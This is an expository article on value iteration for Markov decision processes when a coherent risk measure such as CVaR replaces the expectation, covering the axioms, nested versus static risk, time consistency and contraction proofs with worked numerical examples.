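# Convergence of value iteration when a coherent risk measure replaces the expectation

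## Value iteration and coherent risk measures

Value iteration is an algorithm for solving Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. It starts with a guess at the long-run cost of being in each state and repeatedly improves it. For each state, the algorithm adds the immediate cost of each action to the average estimated cost of the next state, then keeps the action with the smallest sum, which becomes the new guess. Richard Bellman developed the method in the 1950s, and it underlies much of operations research and of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the costs or rewards of its own actions.

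A certain cost of 12 and a one-in-ten chance of a cost of 120 have the same average, but someone who runs a power grid or a pension fund usually treats them differently. A coherent risk measure is a rule that turns a random cost into a single number and can give extra weight to bad outcomes, within limits set by four axioms from mathematical finance. Replacing the average in value iteration with such a measure changes one line of the algorithm but requires larger changes to the theory, because the proof that the iteration converges and the meaning of its limit both depend on properties of the average.

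### Markov decision processes and the Bellman operator

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states x, actions a, costs c(x,a) and transition probabilities P(y|x,a), where P(y|x,a) is the probability that the next state is y after action a in state x. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action. The sets of states and actions are finite unless a result requires infinite ones.

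A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may depend on the whole history and may randomise. A stationary policy depends only on the current state and applies the same rule at every step, and a deterministic policy never randomises. Suppose future costs are discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves the standard theorem that a single stationary deterministic policy is then optimal from every starting state, even compared with policies that use the whole history.

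Write V(x) for the smallest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve from state x. The route to V goes through the Bellman operator B, which takes any function v on the states and returns another:

(Bv)(x) = min over a of { c(x,a) + γ E[v(y)] }, with y drawn from P(·|x,a).

The value (Bv)(x) is the least expected cost of acting once in state x and then incurring a terminal cost γv(y) in the next state y. The function V solves the Bellman equation V = BV. To approximate V, value iteration starts from an arbitrary v₀ and sets vₙ₊₁ = Bvₙ. If v₀ is zero everywhere, vₙ is the optimal expected cost of the problem that stops after n steps.

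The exit chain, a small example with no decisions, shows the mechanism. State 1 has a cost of 1 per step, and at each step the process moves with probability p to state 0, where it stays at no cost. The value of state 0 is zero, and in state 1 the operator gives 1 + γ(1 − p)v(1). With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 this is 1 + 0.81v(1), so value iteration from zero produces 1, 1.81 and about 2.47, and the values keep increasing towards 1/0.19, or about 5.26.

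### Distances between value functions

We usually measure the convergence of iterates in the sup norm, where ‖v‖ is the largest absolute value that v takes on any state and the distance between v and w is ‖v − w‖. An operator is a contraction with modulus m < 1 if applying it to any two functions multiplies the distance between them by at most m. A metric space is complete if every sequence whose terms eventually become arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space, as is true of the functions on a finite set of states. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction of a complete metric space into itself has exactly one fixed point, and the iterates converge to it from any starting point.

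The operator B is a contraction with modulus γ, so Banach's theorem gives the existence and uniqueness of the fixed point V, and convergence to it at the rate ‖vₙ − V‖ ≤ γⁿ‖v₀ − V‖. It also gives a stopping rule that does not require knowing V. Grand-Clément shows that if one more application of B changes v by at most ε(1 − γ), then v is within ε of V, and the value of a policy that picks the minimising actions for v is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the optimum. For the exit chain with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the general bound on the number of iterations is 70. The chain needs only 33, because its error shrinks by a factor of 0.81 per step rather than 0.9. The resulting policy is guaranteed to be within 0.18 of the optimum, a looser bound than the 0.01 for the values.

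The span seminorm of v, its largest value minus its smallest, suits problems in which total cost grows without limit and only the differences between states converge. Those differences are enough to choose an action, because adding a constant to every v(y) changes the cost of every action by the same amount. Adding a constant also leaves the span unchanged, so two functions that differ by a constant are at distance zero, which is why the span is only a seminorm. For the exit chain's value function, with entries 5.26 and 0, the sup norm and span are both 5.26. Adding 100 to both entries raises the sup norm to 105.26 but leaves the span at 5.26. Half the span is the sup-norm distance from v to the nearest constant function. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes* (Shen, Stannat and Obermayer, 2011) uses a more general form of this fact for unbounded costs.

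### The four axioms

A risk measure ρ assigns a number to each random cost X. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that such a number ought to have and gave the name "coherent" to the measures that have them. Their concern was financial regulation, where ρ(X) is the reserve that makes a position acceptable. In the version for costs that Huang and Haskell (2019), in *Stochastic approximation for risk-aware Markov decision processes*, use, the axioms are:

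- Monotonicity: if X is at least Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y). A cost that is never the smaller of two cannot carry the smaller risk.
- Translation invariance: ρ(X + r) = ρ(X) + r for every constant r. A certain extra cost adds exactly its own amount to the risk.
- Convexity: ρ(θX + (1 − θ)Y) ≤ θρ(X) + (1 − θ)ρ(Y) for θ between 0 and 1. Spreading exposure over two costs never gives more risk than the weighted average of their separate risks.
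- Positive homogeneity: ρ(kX) = kρ(X) for k ≥ 0. Doubling every cost doubles the risk.

The expectation satisfies all four axioms, with equality in the convexity axiom. Variance violates several of them, including monotonicity. A certain cost of 100 has variance 0 and a coin flip between 0 and 10 has variance 25, so the coin flip is riskier by variance even though its cost is always lower.

A map that is monotone, translation invariant and zero at zero is a monetary risk measure, even if it is neither convex nor homogeneous. Every coherent measure is monetary, since homogeneity with k = 0 gives ρ(0) = 0. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, trace the wider theory of monetary measures to the same 1999 paper.

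Value-at-risk is monetary and homogeneous but not convex, so it is not coherent. At level α, it is the smallest number x such that the cost is at most x with probability at least α. Two independent loans that each lose 100 with probability 0.04, and otherwise nothing, each have a value-at-risk of 0 at level 0.95. A portfolio holding half of each loan loses something with probability 0.0784, and its value-at-risk at the same level is 50. Diversification therefore raises the measured risk, which violates convexity.

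Whether a theory should require convexity depends on whose behaviour it describes. For costs, a convex risk measure expresses risk aversion and a concave one expresses risk seeking. Shen and colleagues require neither, so that they can model gamblers who avoid risk while winning and seek it while losing, or the reverse. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) likewise treats the monetary axioms as sufficient for risk-aware behaviour, and convexity or concavity as a convenience that fixes the same attitude to risk everywhere. Some convergence proofs use only the monetary axioms, while others also use convexity or homogeneity.

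Much of the literature maximises rewards, which reverses the signs. For example, Grand-Clément's coherent measures are concave, and his conditional value-at-risk averages the lowest returns instead of the highest costs. Treating the cost X as the reward −X and changing the sign of the answer converts between the two conventions.

### The measures in common use

We can compare them on a random cost that equals 0 with probability 0.7, 10 with probability 0.2 and 100 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 2 + 10 = 12.

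Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean of the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. At α = 0.8, the worst fifth of the probability consists of the whole 0.1 at cost 100 and half of the 0.2 at cost 10, so CVaR is (0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 10)/0.2 = 55. The middle outcome has to be split, because averaging only the costs above the value-at-risk of 10 would give 100, and averaging the costs at or above it would give 40. This difficulty arises often with discrete distributions, which are the only kind an MDP with finitely many states produces. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* works out the definition for them and shows that CVaR is coherent.

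Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a second way to compute CVaR, which also finds value-at-risk in the same calculation. It minimises ξ + E[(X − ξ)₊]/(1 − α) over all numbers ξ, where the subscript plus means that negative values count as zero. In the example, ξ = 0 and ξ = 20 both give 60, and the minimum is at ξ = 10, the value-at-risk, where the formula gives 10 + 5 × 0.1 × 90 = 55.

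The table sets CVaR beside the other measures that recur in work on risk-aware MDPs, each with one illustrative parameter.

| Measure | Risk of a cost X | Parameter | Example | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | E[X] | none | 12 | yes |
| CVaR | mean of the worst 1 − α share | α = 0.8 | 55 | yes |
| Mean-CVaR | ηE[X] + (1 − η)CVaR(X) | η = 0.5, α = 0.8 | 33.5 | yes |
| Mean-semideviation | E[X] + λE[(X − E[X])₊] | λ = 1 | 20.8 | yes, for λ from 0 to 1 |
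| Expectile | the m with τE[(X − m)₊] = (1 − τ)E[(m − X)₊] | τ = 0.8 | 32.3 | yes, for τ of at least 0.5 |
| Worst case | largest cost of positive probability | none | 100 | yes |
| Entropic | (1/β) log E[exp(βX)] | β = 0.01 | 17.6 | no |

Mean-CVaR puts some weight η on the ordinary mean, so every outcome affects its value. CVaR alone ignores the low-cost outcomes. In the example, it would still be 55 if the cost of 0 rose to 5.

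Mean-semideviation adds a penalty only for costs above the mean. A more general form raises the excess to a power r of at least 1, averages the result, and takes the r-th root. With r = 2, the example's risk is 39.8. Shen and colleagues let the weight λ be any real number, but monotonicity can fail when λ is above 1. With λ = 2, a position that saves 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise costs nothing has a mean of −0.1 and a semideviation of 0.09, so its risk is −0.1 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.08. This is worse than the zero risk of a position that always costs nothing.

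The expectile balances average overshoot against average undershoot, with unequal weights except at τ = 0.5, where it is the mean. It moves towards the worst case as τ approaches 1. Below τ = 0.5 it is concave and therefore risk-seeking. In *Planning and Learning in Average Risk-aware MDPs*, Wang and Delage (2025) identify it as the only coherent utility-based shortfall measure, a family in which each measure comes from a loss function.

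The entropic measure also belongs to that family and has the longest history in control theory. It is monetary and convex, and it tends to the expectation as β goes to 0 and to the worst case as β grows. However, it is not homogeneous. Doubling the three example costs almost triples its value, from 17.6 to 52.1, whereas CVaR doubles from 55 to 110. The choice of monetary unit therefore matters for the entropic measure unless one adjusts β to match.

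### Coherent risk as a largest expectation

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. Then for every coherent risk measure ρ there is a closed, convex set U of probability distributions, the risk envelope, such that

ρ(X) = max over Q in U of E_Q[X],

where E_Q is the expectation under Q instead of under the original distribution P. This is the dual representation. One direction is easy to see. Each E_Q is monotone, shifts with constants, scales with positive factors and is linear, and taking the largest of several such numbers preserves the first three properties and turns linearity into convexity. The other direction, that no coherent measure escapes this form, takes a separation argument from convex analysis. Artzner and colleagues put the point in practical terms when they described scenario-based methods as universal: choose a set of scenarios, each a probability distribution, and report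 the worst average among them.

For CVaR, the envelope contains every distribution Q with Q(ω) ≤ P(ω)/(1 − α) for each outcome ω, so no outcome's probability may grow by more than a factor of 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.8 that factor is 5. In the example, the expected cost is highest when Q assigns the cost of 100 its maximum probability, 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The cost of 10 could have probability up to 5 × 0.2 = 1, but only 0.5 remains, so Q assigns it 0.5 and the cost of 0 gets probability 0. The maximum expected cost is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55, as before.

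The envelope of the expectation contains only P, while that of the worst case contains every distribution on the outcomes with positive probability under P. The envelope of mean-CVaR lies between these extremes. It consists of the mixtures ηP + (1 − η)Q with Q in the envelope of CVaR, so each outcome keeps at least a fraction η of its original probability.

A convex risk measure without homogeneity is the maximum, over all distributions Q, of the expected cost under Q minus a penalty that depends on Q. For the entropic measure, the penalty is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, which measures how far Q departs from P. In the example, the maximising Q raises the probability of the cost of 100 from 0.1 to about 0.23. The expected cost under Q is 24.6, and subtracting the penalty of 7.0 gives a risk of 17.6.

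### From the average to the risk map

Risk-aware value iteration needs a risk measure for every state and action, since each pair has its own distribution over next states. The risk map R(v|x,a) is the risk of the random number v(y) when y comes from P(·|x,a). Shen and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of the conditional expectation that keeps monotonicity, translation invariance and the value zero at zero. The ordinary and the risk-aware Bellman operators then differ in a single term:

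(Bv)(x) = min over a of { c(x,a) + γ E[v(y)] }

(Tv)(x) = min over a of { c(x,a) + γ R(v|x,a) }

The current cost c(x,a) is certain once the action is fixed, so by translation invariance it can be written inside or outside the risk measure without changing T. By positive homogeneity, so can γ. The entropic measure is not positively homogeneous, so placing γ inside or outside it defines two different problems.

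In the exit chain with p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, replacing the expectation with CVaR at level 0.05 raises the limit of value iteration from 5.26 to 6.79. The effect is the same as if an opponent chose the transition probabilities, within bounds, after seeing the action. The probability of staying in state 1 is 0.9, and the risk envelope allows it to increase to 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947. The operator therefore changes from 1 + 0.81v(1) to 1 + 0.853v(1). At any level of 0.1 or more, the envelope includes the distribution under which the process never leaves state 1, and the limit is 10, the discounted cost of staying there forever.

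T computes a nested risk by applying the risk map step by step from the last period back to the first, and in general this differs from the risk of the total cost. How well the iteration behaves depends on which of three usual criteria is used to add up costs over time. With discounted cost, γ is below 1 and T remains monotone and a contraction with modulus γ in the sup norm, as *Semismooth Newton Methods for Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states for Markov risk measures. With undiscounted total cost, γ equals 1 and the sum is finite only if costs eventually die out. With long-run average cost, γ also equals 1, the total may grow forever, and the criterion is the limit of the accumulated risk divided by the number of steps, as that number goes to infinity.

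## The quantity the risk-aware iteration computes

Ordinary value iteration averages one step at a time, yet its result is the average of the total cost, because an average of conditional averages equals the overall average. Most other risk measures lack this property, so the nested risk that T computes can differ from the risk of the total cost.

Take a fixed policy, set γ = 1 and start from v₀ = 0. One application of T gives c(x₀), the cost of the current state under the policy's action. Two applications give c(x₀) + R(c(x₁)), and N applications give

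c(x₀) + R( c(x₁) + R( c(x₂) + … + R( c(x_N₋₁) ) … ) ).

Each R depends on the state the process has reached at that step. The innermost R measures the risk of the last cost from one step earlier, and each further R measures the risk of everything inside it, taken as a single random cost that becomes known at the next step. The full expression is the nested risk of the cost stream. With discounting, a factor γ multiplies every R.

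When there are actions to choose, v_N is the smallest nested risk that any policy can achieve over N steps. Delage (2025) derives this for three stages in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*. Known costs and discount factors move out of the inner risk measures, as in a single step. Monotonicity then lets the minimisation over later actions move inside the earlier risk measures, because a lower value in any next state can never raise the risk assessed before it. Each later stage can therefore be solved separately.

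### Two steps, then many

Suppose that two independent steps each cost 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, and that the risk measure is CVaR at level 0.8. The second step costs 1 throughout the worst fifth of its outcomes, so the risk remaining after the first step is 1, whatever the first step cost. The first step also has a CVaR of 1, and adding the remaining risk gives a nested CVaR of 2.

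The total cost is 2 with probability 0.04, 1 with probability 0.32 and 0 with probability 0.64. The worst fifth of the distribution contains all of the probability of a cost of 2 and half of the probability of a cost of 1, so the CVaR of the total is (0.04 × 2 + 0.16 × 1)/0.2 = 1.2. The mean is 0.4.

The gap comes from the difference between the two risk envelopes. For the CVaR of the total, an opponent can multiply the probability of a whole path by at most 5, which raises the probability of the path with two costs from 0.04 to 0.2. For the nested CVaR, the opponent can multiply by up to 5 at each step, and so by up to 25 over the path, which raises the same probability to 1.

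The gap widens with the horizon. Over n such steps the nested risk is n, or 1 per step. The CVaR of the average cost behaves quite differently:

| Steps | Nested CVaR per step | CVaR of the average cost | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.206 | 0.2 |

By the law of large numbers, the average of n independent costs concentrates around 0.2 as n grows, so the mean of its worst fifth of outcomes, which is its CVaR at level 0.8, also approaches 0.2. By the dual representation, this CVaR exceeds the mean by at most two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the average is 0.4/√n, so the excess is at most 0.8/√n.

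Under a long-run average criterion, then, only the nested form remains risk-aware in this example. A static measure, applied once to the whole cost, would rank policies by their means because the randomness averages out. Suppose instead that one initial draw made every later step cost 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The long-run average would then be random, and its CVaR at level 0.8 would be 1.

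### Markov risk measures

The nested formula does not by itself guarantee a recursion on states, because in the general theory of dynamic risk the one-step measure used at time t may depend on the whole history up to t. Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, describe this as the fundamental difficulty of the nested formulation. Ruszczyński had resolved it in 2010 by introducing a class he named Markov risk measures. These are built from a transition risk mapping, which takes a function on the state space, the current state and the distribution of the next state, and returns a number. When the state and distribution are fixed, the mapping is a coherent risk measure of the function. A family of one-step measures is Markov if one such mapping generates all of them, so that they depend on the past only through the current state.

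The risk maps R(v|x,a) of Shen and colleagues have the same structure but need only be monetary. For a randomised policy, they take the ordinary expectation over actions and apply the risk measure only to the transition. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, adopt the same convention because a learning algorithm has to try actions at random, and applying the risk measure to that randomness too would penalise exploration as if it were a danger in the environment.

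A small example shows why the restriction to the current state matters. In some state, action A costs 3 for certain, while action B costs 5 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. B has the lower mean (2 against 3), but A has the lower CVaR at level 0.8 (3 against 5). Suppose the decision maker uses the mean after low past costs and CVaR after high ones. The best action then depends on how the process reached the state, so no stationary policy is optimal. A value function with one entry per state also cannot store the result, which is 2 after low past costs and 3 after high ones. The risk measure must also stay the same over time, or the best action could change with the time step.

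The restriction is natural for an MDP. *An Approximate Solution Method for Large Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2012) argues that, given the current state and action, the distribution of the next state doesn't depend on the history, so it is reasonable for the risk attached to that distribution not to depend on it either. A decision maker whose caution depends on past losses can add those losses to the state, though this enlarges the state space.

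*Risk-Averse Control of Markov Systems with Value Function Learning* (2023) states that the deterministic Markov policy obtained from the minimising actions is the best among all history-dependent policies, so using the past cannot improve on it. This is the risk-aware counterpart of the classical theorem for expected discounted cost.

### Time consistency

The main argument for nested risk is that a decision maker using it never regrets a plan merely because time has passed. Suppose two cost streams have the same cost today, and in every situation that could arise tomorrow, the first is no riskier than the second from then on. A dynamic risk measure is time-consistent if, for all such pairs, the first stream is also no riskier than the second today.

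This condition nearly forces the nested form. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, restate the 2010 result for dynamic measures that satisfy the monetary axioms, with today's cost as the constant. Let r be the risk of all costs from tomorrow on, as assessed tomorrow. Consider two streams with zero cost today. One then continues as planned, and the other costs r tomorrow and nothing afterward. Both have risk r tomorrow, so time consistency, applied in both directions, makes them equally risky today. The future therefore affects today's risk only through r, and repeating this step up to the last period gives the nested formula.

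The CVaR of the total cost fails the condition. Adding a random first step before the choice between A and B shows this. The step costs 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and both outcomes lead to the same state. At level 0.8, the worst fifth of the total cost then consists of all outcomes where the first step costs 10 and the worst ninth of those where it costs nothing. The four possible plans compare as follows.

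| After a free first step | After a cost of 10 | CVaR of the total |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 7.5 |
| A | A | 8 |
| B | B | 8.5 |
| B | A | 9 |

The best plan takes the gamble B only after the loss. All outcomes after the loss lie in the tail, so only their mean matters, and B has the lower mean. But applying CVaR at level 0.8 to the remaining cost after the loss favors A. The plan that was optimal at the start is then no longer optimal, although nothing unexpected has happened. The nested CVaR selects A both at the start and later, with a risk of 8.

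The example also shows that the optimal policy for a static objective can depend on history. Luo and Delage treat this dependence as usual, except when the objective is the mean, the best case or the worst case.

The CVaR of the total, by contrast, has a direct meaning. A value of 7.5 means that the total cost averages 7.5 in the worst fifth of cases, which a regulator or patient can understand and anyone can check against a record of outcomes. The distribution of totals does not determine the nested value. If the two independent steps of the earlier example were both revealed at once, the total would have the same distribution, but the nested CVaR would fall from 2 to 1.2. *Martingale Characterizations of Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimization Problems* (2018) states that nested risk is not law-invariant in general, meaning that it does not depend only on the distribution of the total.

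*Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) shows that, under mild conditions, a time-consistent risk measure that depends only on the distribution of a final cost must be either entropic or the worst case, which is the limit of the entropic measures. The only coherent measures in this family are the mean and the worst case.

Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In their model the transition probabilities are themselves random, and the risk measure applies to the expected return across that uncertainty. They prove that a law-invariant measure compatible with Bellman equations must be homogeneous and additive over independent variables. CVaR is not additive in this way, since the two independent steps have a CVaR of 1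 each but their sum has a CVaR of 1.2. Additivity and homogeneity together imply that a random variable has the same risk as the average of n independent copies of it. As n grows, that average tends to the mean, so a suitably continuous measure can only be the expectation. If monotonicity replaces continuity, the measure can also be the best case or the worst case.

### The charge of over-caution

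Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, repeat earlier complaints that policies based on nested risk are harder to interpret and often too conservative. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) presents the Bellman-like recursions of nested measures as an advantage, but also describes the measures as typically hard to interpret.

Two examples support the complaint about caution. Over ten of the independent steps, the nested CVaR at level 0.8 is 10, a total that occurs about once in ten million trials, while the CVaR of the total is 3.8. The gap is more striking in the exit chain because it appears even at a mild level. With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the CVaR of the total discounted cost at level 0.1 is 5.74, not far above the mean of 5.26, but the nested value is 10, the cost of an event with probability zero.

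In one step, CVaR at level α can raise a probability by a factor of at most 1/(1 − α). Over n steps this limit compounds to 1/(1 − α)ⁿ, so the nested CVaR at level α is at most the static CVaR at level 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. For α = 0.1 and n = 50, that static level is about 0.995.

One can treat α as a level of caution per step and choose it accordingly. In the two-step example, a level of 2/3 lowers the nested CVaR to 1.2, which equals the CVaR of the total at level 0.8. For ten steps, a level of about 0.47 gives a nested CVaR of 3.8, again matching the CVaR of the total at level 0.8. Mixing in the mean also lowers the nested risk. With η = 0.5 and α = 0.8, mean-CVaR gives 0.6 per step instead of 1. These adjustments answer the objection that nested risk is too cautious, but only case by case, because the matching level changes with the horizon and the model. Finding that level requires solving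 or simulating the static problem.

One defense of the nested measure is that the timing of information can be a legitimate concern. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* shows that a nested measure built from law-invariant one-step measures depends only on the adapted law, which describes the distribution of the costs together with how information about them arrives. A bank that must hold adequate reserves at the end of every quarter has reason to distinguish a loss that builds up over several quarters from one that becomes known at once. This defense is much weaker when only the final total matters, as with a pension on the day of retirement. The CVaR of the total then describes the aim better, and the question is whether one can compute the optimal policy.

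### Computing the static objective with an extra state variable

One can minimise the CVaR of the total discounted cost by recording in the state how much cost has accumulated. The minimisation formula for CVaR splits the problem in two. The inner problem is to minimise the expected excess of the total cost over a fixed threshold ξ, and the outer problem is a one-dimensional search over ξ. The inner problem is risk-neutral, and its only complication is that the excess depends on the whole path. The state therefore includes a variable z, the unused part of the threshold, which starts at ξ and becomes (z − c)/γ after a cost c.

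In the choice between A and B, where γ = 1, the optimal threshold is 3. After a free first step, z is still 3, so A causes no excess and B causes an expected excess of 0.8. After a first step that costs 10, z is −7 and all further cost adds to the excess, so the expected excess is 10 under A and 9 under B. The minimising actions are therefore A after a free first step and B after a cost of 10. This is the best plan, and its CVaR is 3 + (0.1 × 9)/0.2 = 7.5. The policy depends on history in the original state space but is stationary in the pair (x, z).

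Bäuerle and Ott introduced this construction in 2011. Muni and colleagues point out that its Bellman operator is defective because no cost appears until the end, so the zero function solves the equation on an infinite horizon. The operator is a contraction, but value iteration from any bounded starting function converges to this useless solution. The true value function is unbounded, since the excess grows without limit as z becomes more negative, and value iteration converges to it only from a narrow class of starting functions.

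The proposed remedy subtracts the part of the excess that is already certain. For costs, the new operator adds (c − z)₊ − (−z)₊ at each step. When costs are non-negative, this term is the part of the current cost that exceeds the unused threshold z. It equals zero when z ≥ c and c when z ≤ 0. The values are now bounded by the largest possible discounted cost, and the operator is a contraction with modulus γ on all bounded functions, so value iteration converges to the correct solution from any bounded starting function.

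One such solution covers every risk level, because α enters only in the final search over ξ. The drawback is that the state includes a continuous variable. Muni and colleagues show that this variable can be restricted to a bounded interval without loss. They then round it up or down to a grid, which gives upper and lower bounds on the optimum with an error proportional to the grid spacing.

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a related shortcut that decomposes CVaR using a risk level that changes from step to step. Muni and colleagues cite later proofs that this method optimises the wrong objective and can miss the optimal policy.

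## Discounted costs: why the contraction survives

The risk-aware operator T acts on functions of the original state, so nested risk needs no extra state variable. If γ is below 1 and costs are bounded, T is a contraction with modulus γ in the sup norm, like the risk-neutral operator B. The short proof uses only two of the four axioms, monotonicity and translation invariance.

### The proof

Let v and w be bounded functions on the states, and let d = ‖v − w‖ be the largest gap between them. Then v(y) ≤ w(y) + d for every next state y. For any state x and action a, monotonicity followed by translation invariance gives

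R(v|x,a) ≤ R(w + d|x,a) = R(w|x,a) + d.

Swapping v and w gives the same bound on R(w|x,a) − R(v|x,a), so |R(v|x,a) − R(w|x,a)| ≤ d. Such a map is called non-expansive because it never moves two functions further apart.

Minimising over actions preserves the bound. Let a be an action that minimises c(x,a) + γR(w|x,a). It may not be the best action for v, but it is available, so

(Tv)(x) ≤ c(x,a) + γR(v|x,a) ≤ c(x,a) + γR(w|x,a) + γd = (Tw)(x) + γd.

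Exchanging v and w gives ‖Tv − Tw‖ ≤ γ‖v − w‖. By Banach's theorem, T has exactly one bounded fixed point, and value iteration converges to it from any bounded starting function.

The contraction comes entirely from the discount factor γ, and the risk map only has to preserve it. Since the argument uses neither convexity nor homogeneity, it covers value-at-risk, the entropic measure and risk-seeking measures. Shen and colleagues show that applying one risk map to some state-action pairs and a different one to the rest gives another valid risk map, so value iteration still converges for a decision maker who is cautious in dangerous states and bold in safe ones.

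We still have to show that the fixed point, V_R, is the smallest discounted nested risk. The nested risk of an infinite cost stream is the limit of the nested risks of its truncations. These converge because, by non-expansiveness, adding one more cost after N steps changes the nested risk by at most γᴺ times the largest cost. Take any policy, possibly one that changes from step to step. Since T takes the minimum over actions, V_R = TV_R is at most the value of using the policy's action in the first step, with V_R as the value afterwards. Monotonicity lets us apply the same inequality repeatedly inside the risk map, so V_R is at most the nested risk of following the policy for N steps and then incurring a terminal cost V_R. The terminal cost is multiplied by γᴺ and vanishes as N grows, so no policy can have a nested risk below V_R. A stationary policy that always takes the minimising action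 turns every inequality into an equality, so it is optimal.

### The dual proof and the direct proof

Ruszczyński's 2010 theory of Markov risk measures included value iteration for discounted costs. According to Shen and colleagues, his convergence proof relies on the dual representation, which exists only for coherent measures. In *Contractivity of Bellman Operator in Risk Averse Dynamic Programming with Infinite Horizon*, Kopa and Šmíd (2022) also use the risk envelope to prove the contraction.

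An argument of this kind starts from the distribution Q in the envelope that gives v its largest expectation. The risk of v is E_Q[v], while the risk of w is at least E_Q[w], because Q is one of the candidates in its maximum. Hence

R(v|x,a) − R(w|x,a) ≤ E_Q[v − w] ≤ ‖v − w‖.

The middle term bounds the change in risk by an average of the differences between v and w, with weights from the envelope, so a large error in a state to which Q gives little weight has little effect. The direct proof does not show this. However, the proof that uses the envelope does not cover measures without one, although the contraction holds for them too.

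The direct proof also extends easily to more complicated operators. Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study a decision maker who does not know the transition probabilities and holds a probability distribution over them. An inner risk measure handles the random next state under each candidate set of probabilities, and an outer one handles the uncertainty about which set is correct. Costs may depend on the next state, so they must stay inside the inner measure. Han and colleagues prove that the operator is still a contraction with modulus γ. This follows from the direct proof because the inputs c + γv and c + γw differ by at most γd, and neither risk measure enlarges that difference. Han and colleagues assume that both measures are coherent, but this step needs only the monetary axioms.

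*Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) uses the direct argument for the entropic measure, which has no coherent dual representation. The result holds for both risk-averse and risk-seeking parameters. The paper also covers policy iteration, which alternates between computing the current policy's value and switching to the actions that are best for that value. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ, and in a finite MDP the algorithm stops at an optimal policy after finitely many rounds.

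### The guaranteed rate and the actual rate

The contraction gives the error bound ‖vₙ − V_R‖ ≤ γⁿ‖v₀ − V_R‖. V_R is unknown, but its norm is at most C/(1 − γ), where C is the largest absolute cost. If the iteration starts from v₀ = 0, the error after n iterations is therefore at most Cγⁿ/(1 − γ). The factor γⁿ/(1 − γ) also appears in the error bound of Kopa and Šmíd.

Reducing the bound by a factor of a thousand takes 66 iterations at γ = 0.9, since 0.9⁶⁶ is about 0.00096, and 688 at γ = 0.99. These counts are the same for the expectation, for CVaR at any level and for every other monetary risk measure. Each iteration may take longer with CVaR, because computing it exactly requires ordering the next states by value, while an expectation needs only a weighted sum.

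The actual speed of convergence can depend on the risk measure. In the exit chain with γ = 0.9 and a probability p = 0.1 of leaving the costly state 1, each iteration multiplies v(1) by a factor and then adds the cost of 1. The factor is 0.81 under the expectation, 0.853 under CVaR at level 0.05, and γ itself, 0.9, under CVaR at level 0.5. Starting from zero, v(1) changes as follows.

| Iterations | Expectation | CVaR at level 0.05 | CVaR at level 0.5 |
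|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3.43 | 3.73 | 4.10 |
| 10 | 4.62 | 5.41 | 6.51 |
| 20 | 5.19 | 6.51 | 8.78 |
| 33 | 5.26 | 6.75 | 9.69 |
| 66 | 5.26 | 6.79 | 9.99 |
| Limit | 5.26 | 6.79 | 10 |

The error falls to a thousandth of its starting value after 33 iterations with the expectation, 44 with CVaR at level 0.05 and 66 with CVaR at level 0.5. With the expectation, both discounting and the chance of leaving state 1 shrink the error. CVaR at level 0.5 gives that chance no weight, so only discounting shrinks the error. Without discounting, the value under CVaR at level 0.5 would grow by 1 at every step and never converge.

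Risk aversion can also speed up convergence. Suppose that state 1 has a cost of −1 per step, so that leaving it is the bad outcome. CVaR at level 0.5 then raises the probability of leaving from 0.1 to 0.2, and the recursion becomes −1 + 0.72v(1), with limit −3.57. Under the expectation, value iteration still converges at rate 0.81, to −5.26. The effect of risk aversion on speed depends on whether the risk measure shifts weight towards states where the process lingers or towards states where the remaining cost is already known.

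No choice of coherent risk measure gives a guaranteed convergence rate faster than γ. By translation invariance, adding a constant k to the starting function raises the n-th iterate by exactly γⁿk, so an error that is equal in all states always shrinks by a factor of γ per iteration. Value iteration converges faster in the exit chain because it starts with the correct value for state 0.

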